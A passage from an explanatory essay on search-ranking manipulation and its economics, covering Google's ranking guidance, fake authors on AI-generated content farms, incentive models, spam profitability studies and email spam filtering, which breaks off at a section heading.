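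Google still gave only the month, not the date. Fifteen business days from the announcement ended on December 15, so a later start would meet the minimum, though the minimum wasn't binding until December 17. Google's page about advance notice doesn't specify how many days owners will get, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Documents Advance Notice For Significant Ranking Updates* (2026). Google did say what the update would focus on, which it had not done in its notices for the year's three earlier core updates. Site owners can work toward Google's goal of handling longer questions better, but they still have no specific metric to inflate.

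Site owners can now also send Google feedback about a particular update. Search Engine Journal reports that Google's engineers will consider the submissions together and won't change the ranking of individual pages in response. If at least 50 publishers comment on a change within 30 business days of its completion, Google has to send the CMA details of what they said. This could expose mistakes that secrecy would otherwise hide. But the number of complaints is also a proxy for harm, and the CMA counts separate brands and sites as different publishers even if they have the same owner, so a large publishing group might reach 50 by itself.

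*CMA says Google rankings must be fairer and more transparent* (Press Gazette, 2026) reports that the Professional Publishers Association, a trade body, was disappointed that the CMA would judge Google's compliance by its processes instead of its rankings. A process can look neutral and still push good pages down. But to judge the rankings, the CMA would need somebody to decide which pages deserved to be higher, and publishers who have lost traffic are not neutral about that.

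## Published guidelines and the difference between gaming and improving

Google keeps its ranking signals secret but publishes plenty of advice about what a good page looks like. The owner of a kettle review site who reads that first-hand experience matters may test some kettles, or may just add a sentence claiming to have tested them.

*Gaming* means raising a ranking signal without making the page more useful to the searcher. *Improving* means raising both the signal and the page's usefulness. The difference depends on the effect, not the motive, so an owner who tests kettles only to attract visitors is still improving the page. Buying links to an excellent page is gaming because the links don't make it more useful.

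### Four hard cases

The same change can be an improvement or gaming, depending on how far the owner takes it. Making a page load faster is usually an improvement, because visitors benefit when the wait drops from six seconds to two. But nobody will notice a cut from 0.2 seconds to 0.1, so if an engine still rewards it, the owner is gaming the speed signal. An owner could also speed up a page by deleting useful photographs, such as those that show where limescale collects, which would improve the speed signal but make the page worse.

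Google also advises site owners to use the words people would search for in prominent places, such as the title and main heading. A heading like "How to descale a kettle with citric acid" helps both readers and the search engine identify the topic, while twelve headings that rephrase the same query help only the engine.

An author biography doesn't change the advice on a page, but it can help readers decide how far to trust it. Someone reading about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix benefits from knowing that a chemist wrote the page. The biography helps only if the chemist exists, and neither the reader nor the search engine can verify that from the biography.

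A longer article is an improvement if the extra paragraphs answer something the searcher wanted to know. Otherwise they waste the reader's time. Length is also weak evidence of effort. In Zyppy's *Content Effort*, a former Google rater recalls having to judge every page on effort, along with originality, talent or skill, and accuracy.

Research on SEO as a whole is also mixed. In *Public awareness and attitudes towards search engine optimization*, Lewandowski and Schultheiß (2022) cite studies linking SEO to better usability and accessibility but consider it unclear whether SEO makes results more relevant.

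### Making honest effort the cheapest route

A list of permitted techniques can't separate gaming from improving in cases like these, but engineers can influence which of the two is more rewarding. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when this is possible. In most earlier models, every response to a rule counted as manipulation. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that a rule whose result nobody could influence would prevent gaming but would also remove any reason to improve.

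In their model, someone divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions. The designer can't see the effort, only the features it produces, which in search are the ranking signals. Signal i has the value

F_i = f_i(Σ α_ji x_j)

where x_j is the effort spent on action j, α_ji is how much each unit of that effort contributes to signal i, and f_i is a curve that always rises but may flatten. The simplest score is a weighted sum of the signals, Σ β_i F_i, and the designer chooses the weights β_i.

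Their main example is a student who can study, cheat on a test or copy homework. The same numbers can be used for a website about kettles. Suppose the search engine uses one signal based on the page's text and another based on links. An hour of testing kettles adds 2 points to each signal, because it gives the owner something to write about and gives other people a reason to link to the page. An hour of faking signs of expertise in the text adds 3 points to the text signal only, and an hour of arranging bought links adds 3 points to the link signal only. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each further hour of an activity adds as many points as the first.

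| Hours needed for a score of 100 | Text 0.5, links 0.5 | Text 0.8, links 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing kettles | 50 | 50 |
| Faking expertise | 67 | 42 |
| Buying links | 67 | 167 |

With equal weights, honest testing is the way to reach a high score with the least effort because it raises both signals, even though gaming raises either signal alone faster. If the engine puts 80% of the weight on the text, faking expertise takes the least effort. In this example, testing takes the least effort whenever the weight on the text is between one third and two thirds.

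Sometimes no weighting works. Let h₁ and h₂ be the points that an hour of honest work adds to the two signals, and g₁ and g₂ the points that an hour of the matching kind of gaming adds. The designer can't make the owner work honestly if

h₁/g₁ + h₂/g₂ < 1

Suppose each kind of gaming now adds 5 points an hour instead of 3. The sum is 2/5 + 2/5, or 0.8. An owner can replace each hour of testing with 24 minutes of faking expertise and 24 minutes of buying links, which keeps both signals the same and leaves 12 minutes to raise them further.

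A more complex formula wouldn't solve this. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any rule that rewards higher signals can induce a particular mix of effort, a weighted sum can too. Multiplying the signals makes it harder to gain by inflating just one, but it still rewards gaming more than testing here. Ten hours of testing scores 20 × 20 = 400, while five hours of each kind of gaming scores 25 × 25 = 625.

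The condition also explains why text that is quick to generate is a problem for the whole score. If software lets the owner add 30 points an hour to the text signal, while buying links still adds 3 to the link signal, the sum is 2/30 + 2/3, or 0.73, and no weighting can make testing worthwhile. Adding a third signal could help. If testing raises it by 2 points an hour and a separate trick raises it by 3, the sum rises to 1.4, and some set of weights makes testing worthwhile again. This is a good reason to use many signals, as long as honest work raises all of them and no single trick does.

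The model assumes that the designer knows how much each action contributes and that people respond optimally. A search engine must also use the same weights for owners with very different abilities. If a careless owner gets only 1 point on each signal from an hour of testing, the sum in the original example falls to 0.67, so weights that motivate a good tester won't motivate this owner. Owners also don't know the weights. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to people who may not fully understand how the designer will judge them.

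### When gaming improves the ranking

Effort that does nothing for a page can still make the order of the results better. Berman and Katona (2013), in *The Role of Search Engine Optimization in Search Marketing*, study only "black hat" SEO, meaning tricks that leave a page no more relevant than before. Two sites compete for a single unpaid place in the results. The engine gives each a score

s = q + αe + ε

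where q is the site's quality, e is its SEO effort, α is how well SEO works, and ε is the engine's measurement error. Effort costs a site e²/2, and the winner gains v, the value it places on the visitors.

Suppose one site is better than another by 1 point, and the engine's error for each site is equally likely to fall anywhere between −2 and 2. Without SEO, the better site wins about 72% of the time. Let α be 1, and suppose winning is worth 6 to the better site and 2 to the worse one. If each site chooses its best response to the other, the better site makes three times as much effort as the worse one and wins 82% of the time. SEO has partly corrected the engine's error, because the site with more to gain was also the one searchers should have seen. If the values are swapped, the worse site makes three times as much effort as the better one, and the better site wins only half the time.

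The benefit therefore depends on good sites tending to gain more from visitors than bad ones, on the engine making mistakes, and on SEO not being too powerful. The first condition may hold for shops whose better products earn higher margins. Berman and Katona mention JCPenney, an American department store that used forbidden techniques to reach the top of the unpaid results for searches such as "dresses" and "bedding" in late 2010. Google punished it, but people searching for a dress had still found a shop that sold them. The condition fails for spam sites, which can make a lot of money from visitors while giving them little.

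Adding paid links to the model helps good sites even when the better site isn't the more profitable one. A searcher who finds a poor site in the unpaid position can still click the better site's advertisement, so the unpaid position is worth less to the poor site. But this works only if searchers can recognize a poor site and are willing to keep looking. That is plausible when they are shopping for dresses, but much less plausible when they are reading medical advice from an invented doctor.

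### What Google tells owners and raters

Google's main guidance for site owners is Search Essentials, formerly the Webmaster Guidelines. It includes spam policies and recommends practices such as making links that crawlers can follow. A page can comply with all of this guidance and still not appear in the results.

Google also has a much longer manual for the people it pays to judge search results. The *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2019) told these raters to represent the user. Google says it uses their ratings to evaluate its ranking systems and that the ratings don't directly affect ranking. They can affect it indirectly, because Google has built signals, probably including Panda, that predict what raters would think.

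The manual asks raters to consider four qualities, which Google abbreviates to E-E-A-T:

- **Experience** is first-hand knowledge of the subject. Google (2022) added it to the other three that December.
- **Expertise** is knowledge or skill in the subject.
- **Authoritativeness** is a reputation as a good source on the subject.
- **Trustworthiness** means that the page is accurate, honest and safe to rely on.

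These describe the target, and an engine can't measure any of them directly. Google's advice also mentions visible signs that tend to accompany them. In 2023, Google added questions about who created a page, how and why. According to the text that Search Engine Roundtable reproduced, the questions include whether a page has a byline where readers would expect one, and whether the byline leads to information about the author. Google strongly encouraged accurate bylines and said that owners who clearly identified their authors were probably "on a path to success".

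Search Engine Journal recounts that many people in the SEO industry treated E-E-A-T as a list of ranking signals. They had some reason to, because from 2011 to 2014 Google ran a feature called Authorship, which encouraged writers to mark up their bylines with links to a profile. But Google abandoned the feature, and in January 2024 it said that bylines don't help pages rank.

### Invented experts

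Some publishers put the names of invented authors on their articles. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) investigated Brown Brothers Media, which bought established news sites and filled them with AI-generated articles. The investigation found more than 50 invented writers, many with impressive false credentials, according to a Romanian account of it, *Trei frați au construit un imperiu media bazat pe AI* (Ziua News, 2026). The company had about a dozen staff and got most of its traffic from Google. *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer* (Tangermann, 2026) describes one of the company's invented writers, an engineer whose name appeared on articles at Space Daily.

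Recruiting a real engineer might take weeks, while inventing one takes minutes. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, the ratio of honest to dishonest gains is therefore close to zero, so rewarding bylines would add almost nothing to the sum that has to reach 1. Buying an established site, like buying an expired domain, can also raise several signals at once.

This case shows that publishers imitate the marks of quality Google recommends, but not that the imitation raised their rankings. If bylines don't affect ranking, the invented engineer didn't directly improve the articles' rankings, although she may have persuaded readers to trust the articles and other sites to link to them. The established sites and the number of articles could explain the traffic without her. Imitating the look of journalism is common. The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information* reported that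 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, and the AI detection company Pangram Labs had identified 3,006 undisclosed AI content farms designed to look like the work of human journalists.

In October 2026, Google revised its guidance to warn site owners against fabricating authors with AI-generated portraits, made-up names or false credentials. It said its automated systems treat deception as a signal of low quality. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Warns Against Deceptive Authorship Information* reports that Google had earlier said it wasn't worried about faked author information. Google also added a definition of a page's main content to the same guidance page, and Search Engine Roundtable (2026) lists new material on "EOT/SA", which appears to stand for the effort, originality, talent or skill, and accuracy that raters assess. On a separate page about generative AI, Google told site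 owners to check all AI-generated content manually before publishing it, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Tells Sites To Fact-Check AI Content Before Publishing*.

Much of this was new only to site owners. Google had already told raters to give the lowest rating to pages with made-up author profiles, and a 2025 revision of their manual also treated false claims of independent product testing as deception, according to Search Engine Journal. Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds Fake Author Warning To Helpful Content Guidance* pointed out that Google didn't explain how its systems would recognize a fabricated profile. Raters may also miss one unless they look for the person elsewhere. If they are fooled, a model trained on their ratings could learn to favor convincing biographies.

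Journalists uncovered the Brown Brothers case. *Google Warns Publishers That Fake Writers* (Mancini) reports that the company's sites showed signs of heavy suppression in Google's results after the investigation appeared on September 17. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that the company had halted publication, at least temporarily, by September 30. Google's September spam update began a week after the investigation appeared, so the sites might have lost traffic even without the exposure.

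### Are optimized pages worse?

Schultheiß, Häußler and Lewandowski compared optimized and non-optimized pages in *Does Search Engine Optimization come along with high-quality content?* (2022). They ran 15 health queries on Google, on topics such as acne and epilepsy, and collected 1,059 results. Software using 21 indicators classified 337 pages as optimized and 200 as non-optimized. The researchers excluded Wikipedia and the pages in between, then drew 100 pages from each group.

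Fifty members of the public each rated two optimized and two non-optimized pages from screenshots. Eleven medical librarians each rated five of each kind, and together they covered 110 of the 200 pages. Both groups rated seven qualities on scales from 0 to 100, and the librarians also rated accuracy and balance.

| Average rating | Optimized | Non-optimized |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise (public) | 69.7 | 75.8 |
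| Expertise (librarians) | 67.1 | 77.0 |
| Trustworthiness (public) | 70.9 | 75.9 |
| Trustworthiness (librarians) | 69.1 | 78.8 |
| Accuracy (librarians) | 69.4 | 71.0 |

Only the difference in expertise was statistically significant (p = 0.044), and the evidence for it is weak. If there were no real differences and the seven shared ratings were independent, the chance of at least one result below 0.05 would be about 30%. The ratings overlap, so this figure is rough, but a standard correction for seven tests would require p below about 0.007. The optimized pages also ranked higher, at an average position of 35 compared with 41, and the evidence for this difference was much stronger (p = 0.002).

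Even if the difference in expertise is real, the study can't show that SEO caused it, because the two groups of pages came from different kinds of publishers. Commercial information made up 36% of the optimized pages but 15% of the non-optimized ones, while 39% of the non-optimized pages belonged to doctors' offices and clinics. People may think a clinic knows more about epilepsy than a drug company. The software also counted every page from a known news site as optimized, whatever was on it.

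The way the researchers found the pages could also create a difference. Every page in the study had already appeared in Google's results. A page that got there without basic SEO probably had something else in its favor, such as a respected publisher, so it might look more expert even if SEO had no effect on quality. The raters also judged only how expert a page seemed, so an invented doctor could raise its rating.

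The study gives some reason to worry that optimized pages can outrank pages that readers consider more expert. It can't show how much of the optimization was gaming, because the software could label a page as optimized because it used an SEO plugin, whether the owner used the plugin to write a clearer title or to repeat a keyword. Researchers could find out what SEO does by running controlled tests of single changes and measuring both where the pages rank and how well they answer searchers' questions.

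## Making manipulation unprofitable

The owner of a kettle review site can test kettles or fake the tests, so a search company can try to make testing the better option. That approach doesn't work on someone who sells counterfeit handbags, because no honest work would make Google want to rank the shop. But the seller wants to make money, and will stop manipulating search results if getting visitors that way costs more than the visitors bring in. A search company can therefore leave some exploits open, as long as people lose money by using them.

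### The break-even rule

Suppose a spam page survives for L days before the engine removes it, gets v visits a day, earns r per visit and costs c to make. It makes a profit if

L × v × r > c

so it has to survive for more than c/(vr) days. If a page gets 2 visits a day and earns 2 cents from each, it brings in 4 cents a day. A page that costs $5 to write then needs 125 days to pay for itself. An engine that removes such pages after 100 days makes them a losing business, even though each one ranks for more than three months.

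If software writes the page for 5 cents, the page pays for itself in 1.25 days, so the engine has to remove it within about a day to prevent a profit. When writing a page costs a hundredth as much, the engine has to remove it a hundred times faster to have the same effect.

When pages are cheap, the few that the engine misses can also cover the cost of those it catches. Suppose the engine catches 99 out of 100 pages before anyone visits them, and the last one survives for 125 days and earns $5. At 5 cents a page, the 100 pages cost $5, so the spammer breaks even. At $5 a page, the spammer would lose $495.

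Search engines can reduce L by detecting spam faster and reduce v by demoting it. Other defenders can reduce r, for example by getting a bank to stop handling a seller's card payments, or raise c by making something the spammer needs more expensive.

### What spam earns

Spammers don't publish financial accounts, so researchers have had to infiltrate their operations to learn what they earn. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent email spam. Storm's operators passed instructions to the hijacked computers through intermediate machines, and the researchers ran eight of these. They changed the links in messages that Storm was already sending so that they led to a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy. The copy returned an error at checkout, so the researchers counted attempted purchases rather than completed sales.

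| Stage of the pharmacy campaign | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages assigned for sending | 347,590,389 |
| Messages that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 |
| Attempts to buy | 28 |

The 28 shopping baskets came to $2,731.88, or about $7.90 per million messages. Online pharmacies typically paid about half of each sale to whoever brought in the customer, which would leave the spammer about $3.90 per million. Hiring someone to send a million messages cost a little under $80, according to an estimate the researchers cite. A spammer who paid that price would have spent about 20 times what they earned in commission.

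Filters probably deserve some of the credit. Mail servers accepted only about a quarter of the messages, and the large webmail services let almost none of the researchers' test messages into an inbox. But Storm's operators kept sending pharmacy spam, and Kanich and colleagues suspected that the operators were running the campaign for themselves. Their main cost would then have been the wages of perhaps two or three good programmers. The researchers estimated that they had seen 1.5% of the network's activity, which would put total sales at around $7,000 a day. If so, the campaign was profitable only because the operators owned the botnet and didn't have to rent one.

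These figures come from one botnet over 26 days, and the researchers strongly warned against applying them elsewhere. Because there were only 28 attempted purchases, the true rate could plausibly have been a third lower or almost 50% higher.

Spam that earns little can still do a lot of harm. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that email spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, about 100 times the $200 million or so that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in worldwide. A passage that New Statesman quoted lists wasted time, genuine messages lost in junk folders, extra servers and anti-spam services among the costs, but gives $20 billion as the worldwide total, not the American one. A working-paper version by Reiley and Rao (2012) put the loss at $100 for every dollar of spammers' profit, rather than revenue, and called this three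 times the ratio for car theft.

A defense can therefore be worthwhile even if it costs much more than the spammers earn. Adding $200 million to spammers' costs would offset all their revenue, and that is only 1% of the estimated harm. Society wouldn't recover the full $20 billion, because some of it pays for defenses that would have to stay in place. Search probably has the same imbalance. The $5 page in the example needs 250 visits to break even. If each visit wastes 30 seconds, searchers lose about two hours for the page's owner to recover $5.

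### Three banks

To make spam unprofitable, it makes sense to look for whatever spammers would find hardest to replace. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced the whole chain from a spam email to a delivered product. Most spammers worked on commission for affiliate programs, businesses that supplied the online shops and arranged payment and delivery. Each sale needed a domain name, servers, a supplier and a bank willing to accept card payments for the shop.

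The researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months in 2010 and made more than 100 purchases of drugs, herbal products, replica goods and software. The 76 purchases for which they obtained payment details went through 13 banks. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods, weighted by how much spam advertised them. They didn't buy from every shop, so this figure assumes that shops in the same program used the same bank. Their purchases supported that assumption with two exceptions.

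Concentration alone doesn't make a resource a good target for intervention. One company had registered almost 40% of the domains, but spammers could easily have switched to another. Levchenko and colleagues therefore measured the damage from losing a resource as the cost of replacing it plus the revenue lost in the meantime. The table combines their figures with some from *Priceless*, a follow-up study by McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012).

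| What the spammer loses | Cost of a replacement | Time to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| A domain name | Under $1 if bought in bulk | Minutes |
| A hijacked computer that hosts the site | Between half a cent and 20 cents | Available on demand |
| An account for taking card payments | Set-up fees, plus any money the old bank keeps | At least five days, often weeks |

The money a bank withholds can be the largest cost. Banks that accept risky merchants commonly hold back 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days, in case customers dispute their payments. A pharmacy with sales of $1 million a month could have up to $600,000 withheld, and might lose all of it if the bank closed its account after a complaint.

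*Click Trajectories* only predicted that pressure on banks would work. *Priceless*, by some of the same researchers, examined what happened when companies applied that pressure. Brand owners bought counterfeits of their own products and sent the evidence to the card networks, which identified the seller's bank and threatened it with fines. McCoy and colleagues followed 40 affiliate programs over two years and found that a focused campaign had devastated credit card sales of counterfeit software. Less careful efforts against pharmacies did less damage, although some programs closed and others turned to riskier ways of taking payment.

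This is fairly strong evidence, but it isn't a controlled experiment. Visa also tightened its rules for pharmacies and sellers of counterfeits in June 2011, so it is hard to separate the effect of the complaints from that of the new rules. *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016) offers some support from a different trade, services that attack websites for a fee. It concluded that pressure on their payment system could limit what they did.

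### Demotions, seizures and spare domains

Sellers of counterfeit luxury goods depended heavily on search. For *Search + Seizure* (2014), Wang, Der and colleagues collected Google's top 100 results daily for eight months, using 100 queries in each of 16 categories, most of which covered a single brand. They found 2.77 million results that led to counterfeit shops, usually through *doorways*, pages that rank for a query and send the visitor on to a shop. In the five worst categories, these results peaked at between 31% and 42% of the top 100.

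The researchers estimated sales from the shops' order numbers, which increased by one with each order. If they placed order 500 one week and order 570 the next, customers had placed up to 69 orders in between. Some customers would have left without paying, so this method gives a maximum for sales.

Demotion seemed to work when it was thorough. One of the largest campaigns lost most of its search results in December 2013. Its orders soon slowed, and its shops later stopped processing them. But the researchers didn't know whether Google had demoted the doorways or the operators had stopped promoting them. Another campaign had almost nothing in the top ten for most of March 2014, yet its orders stayed high, apparently because it still had hundreds of results further down. Pushing spam off the first page may not reduce visits enough to make it unprofitable.

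Google's warning that a site might be hacked had less effect. It appeared on only 2.5% of the results that led to counterfeit shops. Where the researchers could measure the delay, a doorway had been active for 13 to 32 days on average before Google labeled it.

Brand owners also asked courts to seize the shops' domains. Two firms acting for them seized almost 40,000 domains in about two years, but these included only 290 of the 7,484 shops in the search data, or 3.9%. Those 290 shops had already been in the results for about seven to ten weeks on average. New shops at different addresses replaced 187 of them, typically within a week or two of the seizure.

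One counterfeit Chanel shop shows why domains were easy to afford. It got about 1,500 visits a day and made roughly one sale for every 151 visits. Wang and colleagues say that a counterfeit handbag might sell for $250 and cost $20 to make. If the shop's bags were similar, each visit was worth up to $1.50 before shipping and other costs, so a $10 domain would pay for itself after seven visits.

At that rate, a week offline would cost the shop around $16,000 in lost sales, far more than the price of the domain. Sellers kept spare domains ready to avoid such losses, and one campaign redirected its doorways within 24 hours of a seizure. A legal seizure could cost brand owners 50 to 100 times as much as a new domain cost the sellers. To do real damage, brand owners would have had to seize the spare domains too, or act against something the sellers couldn't keep in reserve.

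### Choosing which cost to raise

For a site funded by advertising, the scarce resource may be a domain that search engines trust. Suppose an engine shows pages only from domains with an established reputation, and a spammer puts 100 pages on each domain. The table gives the number of days each page must survive if it still earns 4 cents a day.

| Cost of the domain | Domain cost per page | Days needed if writing costs $5 | Days needed if writing costs 5 cents |
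|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 10 cents | 127.5 | 3.75 |
| $1,000 | $10 | 375 | 251 |

Cheap writing cuts the time the spammer needs by a factor of 34 with a $10 domain, but by only a third with a $1,000 domain. Doubling the 5-cent cost of writing would add 1.25 days, while doubling the price of the $1,000 domain would add 250 days. Search engines therefore have good reason to target bought and borrowed reputations, as Google did in its 2024 spam policies, rather than try to make text more expensive.

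However, a domain's reputation is easier to steal than a bank account. Most of the doorways in *Search + Seizure* were on hacked sites, so the spammers got good reputations for far less than the owners had spent building them. In *Juice*, Wang, Savage and Voelker (2013) infiltrated a network of hacked sites used for SEO and found that it was fairly small and changed little over time, which they took as a sign that defenders were putting little pressure on it. Reputation is scarce for spammers only if site owners keep attackers out, or if search engines notice quickly when someone else takes control of a trusted site.

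The increase in cost also has to be large enough to make a scheme unprofitable. Google (2015) reported that it had made Google accounts 30–40% more expensive on the black market by studying how people registered them in bulk. If accounts were a spammer's only expense, a scheme that used to break even after 125 days would now need 163 to 175 days. That would stop some schemes, but not one that usually lasts a year.

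### When the rule fails

Some people manipulate search for reasons other than money. Pranksters linked George W. Bush to "miserable failure" for fun, and whoever pays for the pro-Russian Pravda network presumably cares more about influence than advertising revenue. Higher costs can still limit what such people do. A sponsor with $100,000 can pay for 2 million pages at 5 cents each but only 20,000 at $5. But the sponsor won't stop just because the pages lose money, and 20,000 pages may be enough for queries that few other sites answer.

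Spammers who do want money may move somewhere easier instead of giving up. If a tactic earns $100 a week and the next best earns $80, blocking the first costs the spammer only $20 a week. The counterfeit sellers could easily switch, because a single campaign often promoted many brands and could shift its effort if one brand's owner became aggressive. Wang and colleagues also observed that when one campaign disappeared, others filled the gap. A defender who measures only the tactic or brand it protects will overestimate how much abuse it has prevented. *The Economics of Spam by Rao and Reiley* (2012), a blog post that reproduces the two economists' abstract, similarly warns that proposals for stopping email spam may ignore spammers' ability to adapt.

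Falling production costs are the most serious problem for search, because a defense that is unprofitable to evade one year can become profitable to evade the next. Brown Brothers Media bought established news sites to fill with AI-generated articles. This is consistent with the table, since a trusted domain becomes the main thing worth paying for once text is nearly free. NewsGuard and Pangram Labs identified thousands of AI content farms, which suggests that many others also find cheap text worth publishing, though this count doesn't show how many make a profit.

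Writing costs fell a hundredfold in the example, but cleanup doesn't seem to have sped up nearly as much. The gaps between Google's spam updates shrank by a factor of about two and a half during 2026. These gaps are only a rough guide to how long spam survives, because Google's automated systems also work between updates.

Britain's new rules on advance notice could matter more now for the same reason. If Google has to give six weeks' warning of a new spam policy, a page that earns 4 cents a day will bring in $1.68 before the policy takes effect. That is about a third of the cost of a $5 page, so nobody would write one just to earn money during the notice period, but it is more than 33 times the cost of a 5-cent page.

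## Email spam and payment fraud as parallel cases

Email providers and banks have a problem much like the search engine's. An email provider wants to deliver the mail people want, and a bank wants to make the payments its customers intend. Neither can observe what people want or intend directly, so each relies on a proxy, and other people make money by beating it. Both industries report low failure rates. Whether these rates support the argument that repeated correction can keep search ranking on target depends on what keeps them low.

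### Scoring the words in a message

Many early spam filters used hand-written rules. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) found that looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection, along with 1.2% of his legitimate mail. After six months of adding rules, he was still struggling to catch the last few percent of spam, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail. He then tried using word counts to score messages.

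His filter started with about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. It counted how often each word appeared in each pile and doubled the legitimate count, to protect good mail. A word that appeared 90 times in spam and 5 times in legitimate mail would score 90/(90 + 10), or 0.9. When a new message arrived, the filter took the fifteen words with scores furthest from 0.5 and combined them. For three words with scores p₁, p₂ and p₃, the probability of spam is

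p₁p₂p₃ / (p₁p₂p₃ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃))

This is Bayes' rule, assuming that spam and legitimate mail are equally common and that words occur independently of each other within each kind. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.162/(0.162 + 0.008), or about 0.95. Graham's filter treated anything above 0.9 as spam, so it would block this message.

Graham reported that the filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and blocked no legitimate mail. He had tested it on his own mail, and he recommended using it to filter each person's mail separately. He often received messages about the programming language Lisp, and spammers never mentioned it, so the word worked almost like a password. He thought spammers would find it hard to imitate the ordinary mail of millions of different people.

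They didn't have to imitate it very well. If the spammer adds two innocent words with scores of 0.1 to the message above and leaves the sales pitch unchanged, the result falls from 0.95 to 0.2 and the message gets through, because each word with a score of 0.1 cancels one with a score of 0.9. Lowd and Meek studied this *good-word attack* in their 2005 paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, using 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled.

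"Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters" reports attacks on two filters, a naive Bayes filter like Graham's and a maximum entropy filter, which sets the weights of all the words together. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam to the naive Bayes filter, because spammers had already used random words in many messages. Words that were common in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam worked much better, and about 110 to 150 of them got half the blocked spam through. An attacker who could send the filter tens of thousands of test messages needed only 29 words to do the same against naive Bayes and 9 against maximum entropy. The maximum entropy filter had missed 31% less spam without an attack, so the more accurate filter was easier to fool, as was often true of the language models that rank documents.

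The only remedy Lowd and Meek found was frequent retraining. Their attacks had made the naive Bayes filter block 63% or 87% less spam, depending on how carefully the attacker chose the words. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had originally. This result slightly overstates how well retraining works, because the spam in the final test used the same word lists as the spam in the retraining data. Lowd and Meek said they assumed, and hoped, that providers could retrain faster than spammers could find new lists.

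The speed of retraining matters a great deal. Suppose spammers find a new list every week. If the provider retrains after one day, the weaker attack lets through 63% of otherwise blocked spam for one day in seven, or 9% on average. If retraining takes the whole week, the average is 63%.

### Filtering as a game

A provider could also try to anticipate the spammer. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated filtering as a game in which each side has gains and losses. In the paper's simplest test, the spammer gained 20 for every spam message that got through and lost 1 for every word added, so disguising a message was worthwhile if it took 12 extra words but not if it took 25. The filter gained 1 for a correct decision, lost 1 for missing spam, and lost at least 10 for blocking a legitimate message.

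The spammer finds the easiest disguise that would get spam past an ordinary naive Bayes filter. The new filter then checks each message that seems innocent and computes which spam messages the spammer could profitably have turned into it. If spam of that kind is common enough, the filter blocks the message.

The researchers tried this on mail from a linguistics discussion list. The table shows the results with a penalty of 10 for blocking a legitimate message.

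| Filter and attack | Spam missed, out of 481 | Legitimate mail blocked, out of 2,412 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, no attack | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, spammer adds words | 481 | 2 |
| New filter, spammer adds words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary filter, spammer uses synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| New filter, spammer uses synonyms | 164 | 1 |

Anticipating the spammer's changes removed all the damage from added words and most of the damage from synonyms. It also kept two legitimate messages from being marked as spam, on the assumption that a spammer would have disguised anything so suspicious. But the test assumes that the filter's designer knows the spammer's costs, and that the spammer chooses the best disguise for the old filter, unaware that it has changed. Lowd and Meek called these assumptions unrealistic.

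Dalvi and colleagues also let the spammer and the filter keep responding to each other, and the two never reached a stable state. Once the spammer had used certain innocent words heavily, the filter learned to treat them as signs of spam. The spammer dropped them, the filter came to treat them as innocent again, and the spammer went back to them, so the filter's performance alternated between two levels. In this small version of the correction loop, the exploitation never ended but the damage was limited, partly because the spammer had only one tactic and could add only 20 words. *Adversarial Classification* names web search and fraud detection among the areas with similar arms races, and predicts that nobody will ever fully automate the defense.

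### From the message to the sender

Spammers can change their wording with little effort, so providers came to rely more on evidence about who sent a message. Graham's filter already counted words in the headers, which record where a message came from, and he guessed that the headers would be harder to disguise than the text.

Email originally let anyone put any address in the "From" line. Three standards now make this harder. SPF lets the owner of a domain list the servers that may send its mail. DKIM adds a cryptographic signature that the receiving server can check. DMARC lets the owner tell receivers what to do with mail that claims to come from the domain but fails these checks.

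A message that passes authentication can still be spam, because spammers can authenticate domains of their own. But authentication lets a provider give each sender a reputation. If many recipients report mail from a domain, the provider can block later messages from it regardless of their content. The spammer can cheaply replace the domain, but the new one has no history of sending mail that people wanted.

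Google made authentication compulsory for large senders in 2024. Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, announced three requirements for anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. They must authenticate their mail, offer one-click unsubscribing from commercial messages, and keep the share of their mail that recipients report as spam below a threshold. Google slows down bulk mail that fails the checks and, according to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, returns an error code that identifies the unmet requirement. Search companies rarely give site owners such a specific diagnosis. Email providers can be this specific because an honest sender can easily fix the fault, and a spammer who fixes it becomes easier to identify. Enforcement became stricter in November 2025, according to *Google is making email sender requirements stricter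 starting Nov 2025*, a page from the email security company Palisade.

By October 2024, Google was reporting that Gmail users had received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion that year, and that 50% more bulk senders were following its recommended practices. Valimail, which sells authentication services, relays these figures in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. The effects are large, but the figures measure compliance with the rules. If a spammer authenticates a domain and sends the same spam from it, the number of unauthenticated messages falls and the recipient is no better off. To find out how much the rules helped, we would need to know how much unwanted mail reached inboxes before and after.

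### How often the filters fail

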